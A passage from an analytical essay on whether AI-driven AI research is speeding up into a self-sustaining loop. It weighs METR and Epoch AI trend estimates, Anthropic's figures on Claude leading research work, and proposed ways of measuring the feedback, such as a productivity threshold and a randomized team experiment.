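An earlier change also has to be allowed for, because Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up compared with a straight-line trend from 2023. The best explanation seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They brought a single jump in performance and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models.

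METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, so it probably includes models from both before and after this change. That would lower the earlier rate and make the past year look faster. Some of the 1.9 may therefore be a delayed effect of an idea people had, and have little to do with AI doing research. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration.

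### What would show a self-sustaining loop?

AI doing a growing share of AI research doesn't by itself show that improvement is sustaining itself, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. For that, each cycle of improvements has to add to the ability to make the next ones. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

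The automated share of AI research could rise even as the feedback loop from AI to faster AI research weakens, because companies will tend to automate the easiest work first, and the remaining human steps may limit progress.

More convincing evidence would be a rate of progress that kept rising over several generations of models, after correcting for extra staff, chips and data. If f is 0.5, the early gains quickly level off, so three or four more years of data at the present pace would look very different from what we would see if f were above 1. But if f is above 1, that may be too long to wait.

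Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold offers a quicker check. A company could estimate how much each extra point on the index adds to research productivity, publish the estimate for every new model and watch whether it was approaching 15%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the strength of this feedback loop arguably the most important thing to measure on this question. The threshold would need updating as the technology changed, but a rise from 9% to 12% to 14% would be a useful warning even if the exact threshold was uncertain.

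An experiment would be better still. Anthropic or OpenAI could randomly assign some research teams to use its newest internal model for a month or two while the others used the previous one. Each team would have the same computing budget, and the company would compare how much they improved the efficiency of training. METR's second trial with programmers ran into trouble because many of them refused to work without AI, but in this experiment everyone would have it. Some teams would work more slowly for a few weeks, but the companies' leaders said in September that they wanted to slow down.
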